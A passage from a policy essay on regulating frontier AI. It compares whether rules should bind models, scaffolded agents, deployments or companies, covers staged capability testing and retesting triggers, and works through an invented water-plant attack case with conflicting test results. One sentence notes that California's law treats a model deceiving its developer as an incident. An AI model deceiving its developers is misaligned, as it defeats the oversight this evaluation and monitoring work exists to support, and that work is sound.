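The harder objection, which Gardhouse and colleagues raise, is that rules for large developers may miss highly capable agents from smaller ones, such as the security firm with 30 staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede the point. They think that if dangerous capabilities spread well behind the frontier, company rules would still be necessary but might not be adequate, and they admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risk.

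### How the candidates compare

| | Model | Scaffolded system | People and setting | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks harm | Partly; compute does so less and less | Well, for attacks on computers | Best | Loosely, since spending isn't danger |
| Measurable before release | Yes | Only with existing scaffolds | Slowly, and for few uses | Yes, from its accounts |
| Ways to split it | Many small models | Parts from different suppliers | Tasks shared among users | Subsidiaries, which the law can combine |
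| Who can act | Developer | Whoever assembles it | Deployer, but not a criminal user | Management |
| Lasts as scaffolds change | Poorly | Only with retesting | Only with new trials | Well |

Much of this disagreement is indirect, because the sources address different questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly discuss whom the law should cover, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss where defences should go, and the Knight essay is mainly about how to understand a harm. A law could bind companies and still define danger by what scaffolded systems and human-model teams can do, which is probably the best arrangement. The model would still be the first thing to check, and the thing to control before anyone publishes its weights.

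A spending trigger would still miss the security firm. The law could therefore apply to any company that spends more than the set amount or sells a system that passes an agreed capability test. The second condition would again give sellers a reason not to test their own systems, so someone else would have to be able to run the test.

### Quick checks before expensive tests

Trials with people are too expensive to run on every model. If developers release 40 models a year and a trial costs $1.9 million, roughly what the Active Site trial cost, running one for every model would cost $76 million a year. If a quick automated test costs $3,500, roughly what AISI's hacking tests cost, testing all 40 models and running trials only for the four most worrying would cost about $7.7 million.

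The weakness is that a model wrongly cleared by the quick test never reaches the trial. If the quick test misses 10% of dangerous models and the trial misses 20% of those that remain, the two together miss 28%. Regulators can reduce this loss by setting a low threshold for the quick test and by sending a few randomly chosen models that it clears to the trial anyway. The quick test should also suit the threat. For cyberattacks it should be an agent test, because RAND's trial with people was a poor predictor of what an agent could do.

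The European Commission's Code of Practice already contains a version of this design. The lighter tests that companies run at trigger points don't have to meet the Code's full standard for evaluations. If those tests, monitoring after release or a serious incident raise concerns, the company widens or deepens its assessment, or does a full one. It can keep any earlier findings that still hold, which makes frequent checks less work.

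Lawmakers can also use a model to trigger duties that apply to the whole company. A company that had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations would have to manage risks across all its activities, including smaller models and staff vetting. California and New York already identify developers in much this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step, though it still has the problems of counting compute.

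### Dividing the duties

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the fair criticism that current thresholds set out what developers should do as capability rises, but barely cover who else may obtain that capability. A workable approach would make each company responsible for the part it controls. The developer would test the model with the best public scaffolds and publish the set-up, a company that adds a scaffold would test its effect, and the deployer would decide what the system can reach and monitor its behavior.

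The security firm could afford its share, which would be to repeat the developer's published test with its own scaffold and report a large rise, such as the one from none of ten networks to seven. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against AISI's hardest network, ten runs would cost less than $2,000. Building a realistic network is the expensive part, so a public institute would probably have to provide one.

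Downstream companies also need help from upstream ones. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that a deployer can't manage an agent's risks without timely information and the technical means to monitor or override the agent. They suggest that the EU's AI Office pool what companies already report. The office had about 125 staff across six units in late 2025, while the experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit alone.

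Some risks remain even if every company meets its obligations. When thousands of agents use the same model, one flaw can affect all of them at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) therefore proposes overseeing the shared exposure in addition to each firm's own checks, as regulators do for banks. If a hobbyist posts a powerful scaffold anonymously, there is no company to hold to a requirement, so the model's developer or a public institute has to notice the scaffold and retest the model with it.

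### When to assess again

Brundage and colleagues propose listing the conditions each finding depends on and treating the finding as expired when any of them changes. Things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, might need a review once or twice a year. Each release or incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor settings that change daily.

| Change | Who is likely to notice | What to repeat |
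|---|---|---|
| A better public scaffold | Developer, or an institute that follows benchmarks | Agent test with that scaffold |
| A new tool or permission | Company that grants it | Agent test with the tool, and the list of what the agent can reach |
| A new model version | Developer, then its business customers | Quick tests, then any finding they put in doubt |
| Cheaper computing | Anyone who follows prices | Agent test with the budget an attacker can now afford |
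| A serious incident | Developer, deployer or authorities | Tests of the steps that people or the system carried out |

A fall in price is easy to overlook because the model doesn't change. Suppose testers allowed 50 million tokens because a gang could buy that many for $1,000. If the price falls by three quarters, the same money buys 200 million. If each doubling of the token budget adds 5 percentage points to the gang's chance of success, that chance has risen by 10 points.

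Incidents provide evidence that no test can, but they come late. The Code of Practice partly deals with this by including near misses and incidents involving similar models, so a company can learn from its competitors' incidents. The content of an incident report matters too. Singhal objects that California's law, in defining a model's deception of its developer as an incident, leaves out whoever prompted or configured the model. Without those details, an assessor wouldn't know whether to retest the model, the scaffold or the way people were using them.

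It is hard to decide how large a change must be to trigger retesting, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard. If every software update were a trigger, testers would be constantly retesting. If only "major" changes were, a company could avoid retesting by classifying every change as minor. A measured trigger, such as a 10-point rise on a quick test, seems better than either, provided that someone is required to run the test on a schedule.

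### One decision with conflicting results

The figures in this example are invented. A company wants to release a model, and its assessors are considering a group of five people with ordinary computing skills who want to shut down a town's water plant. The plant's office computers are online but its control computers aren't, so someone has to get inside and work on the equipment there, which the assessors judge to be the bottleneck.

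They run three tests, with a danger line set in advance for each.

| Test | Result | Danger line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions, model alone | 58% correct | 70% | Below the line |
| Unattended agent against office networks | 12 of 20 taken over (60%) | 30% | Above the line |
| Teams at a mock plant, using a chat window | 6 of 20 succeed, against 3 of 20 without AI | Uplift of 20 points | Inconclusive |

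The team trial found an uplift of 15 points, with a margin of error of about 25, so the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 10 points to an uplift of about 40.

If the threshold is crossed, the company must sell the model only to vetted customers, which would cost it $40 million. If the model really does pose this threat and the company sells it without vetting customers, the expected harm is $400 million.

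Under the first rule, the highest result governs. The agent result is twice its danger line, so the model has crossed the threshold. The rule is simple and hard to manipulate, but here the agent test left out the step most likely to stop the attack.

Under the second rule, the *threat-matched result governs*. The bottleneck involves people on site, so the matching result is the team trial's, which is inconclusive. The rule therefore needs a default for inconclusive results. The Code of Practice gives some support for a cautious default, since it invokes the precautionary principle for risks that the data can't yet settle.

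The third rule is a *weighted judgement*. An assessor can make it explicit by dividing each result by its danger line, which gives 0.83, 2.0 and 0.75, and taking a weighted average. With weights of 20%, 30% and 50%, the average is 1.14 and the model has crossed the threshold. With weights of 30%, 10% and 60%, it is 0.90 and the model hasn't. Both sets of weights are defensible, so an assessor who chooses them after seeing the results can decide whether the model crosses the threshold.

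| Rule | Verdict | Cost if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest result | Crossed | $40 million |
| Threat-matched, unclear counts as crossed | Crossed for now | $40 million, or less if a better trial comes soon |
| Threat-matched, unclear counts as not crossed | Not crossed | $400 million |
| Weighted, first set of weights | Crossed | $40 million |
| Weighted, second set of weights | Not crossed | $400 million |

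Assessors who use judgement instead of fixed weights can consider evidence that a formula would miss, but outsiders can't check how they decided. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the Trump administration has regularly prevented releases of leading models on unspecified criteria. Without knowing the criteria, developers can't tell which results to improve, and the public can't judge whether the decisions were sound.

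A single case doesn't show how often each rule goes wrong. Suppose assessors face 100 such decisions, and 25 of the models are dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted | Total cost of errors | Total if each miss costs $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest result | 1 | 45 | $2.2 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Threat-matched, unclear counts as crossed | 3 | 20 | $2.0 billion | $12.8 billion |
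| Threat-matched, unclear counts as not crossed | 12 | 3 | $4.9 billion | $48.1 billion |
| Weighted judgement | 7 | 12 | $3.3 billion | $28.5 billion |

With these error rates, the cautious threat-matched rule is the cheapest when a miss costs between about $80 million and $500 million. Above $500 million, the highest result should govern. Other error rates would change these cutoffs, but the pattern is likely to hold, because a rule that reacts to any alarming test misses little but restricts a lot. The highest-result rule therefore suits releases of weights and attacks that could kill very large numbers of people. The cautious threat-matched rule is usually better for harms that a company can still limit after release. Brundage and colleagues suggest that expert regulators could grant quick exemptions, which would make false alarms cheaper under any of the rules.

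In the water plant case, the company should therefore sell to vetted customers while it runs a better trial. If the true success rates are 15% and 30%, the trial would need about 95 teams with AI and 95 without, based on the formula used for the Active Site trial. The company should also give the teams with AI the agent instead of the chat window, since real attackers would have the agent.

Suppose 16 of 95 teams succeed with the agent and 13 of 95 without AI. The uplift is about 3 points, with a range from −7 to 13, which is below the 20-point line. The company can then lift the restrictions it imposed for this threat. It still needs safeguards against attacks on office networks, because the agent test matches that threat. The conclusion also depends on the control computers staying offline. If plants start connecting them to the internet, the bottleneck may disappear, and the agent's 12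 successes in 20 runs would be a reason to restore the restrictions while the assessors test the new connection.
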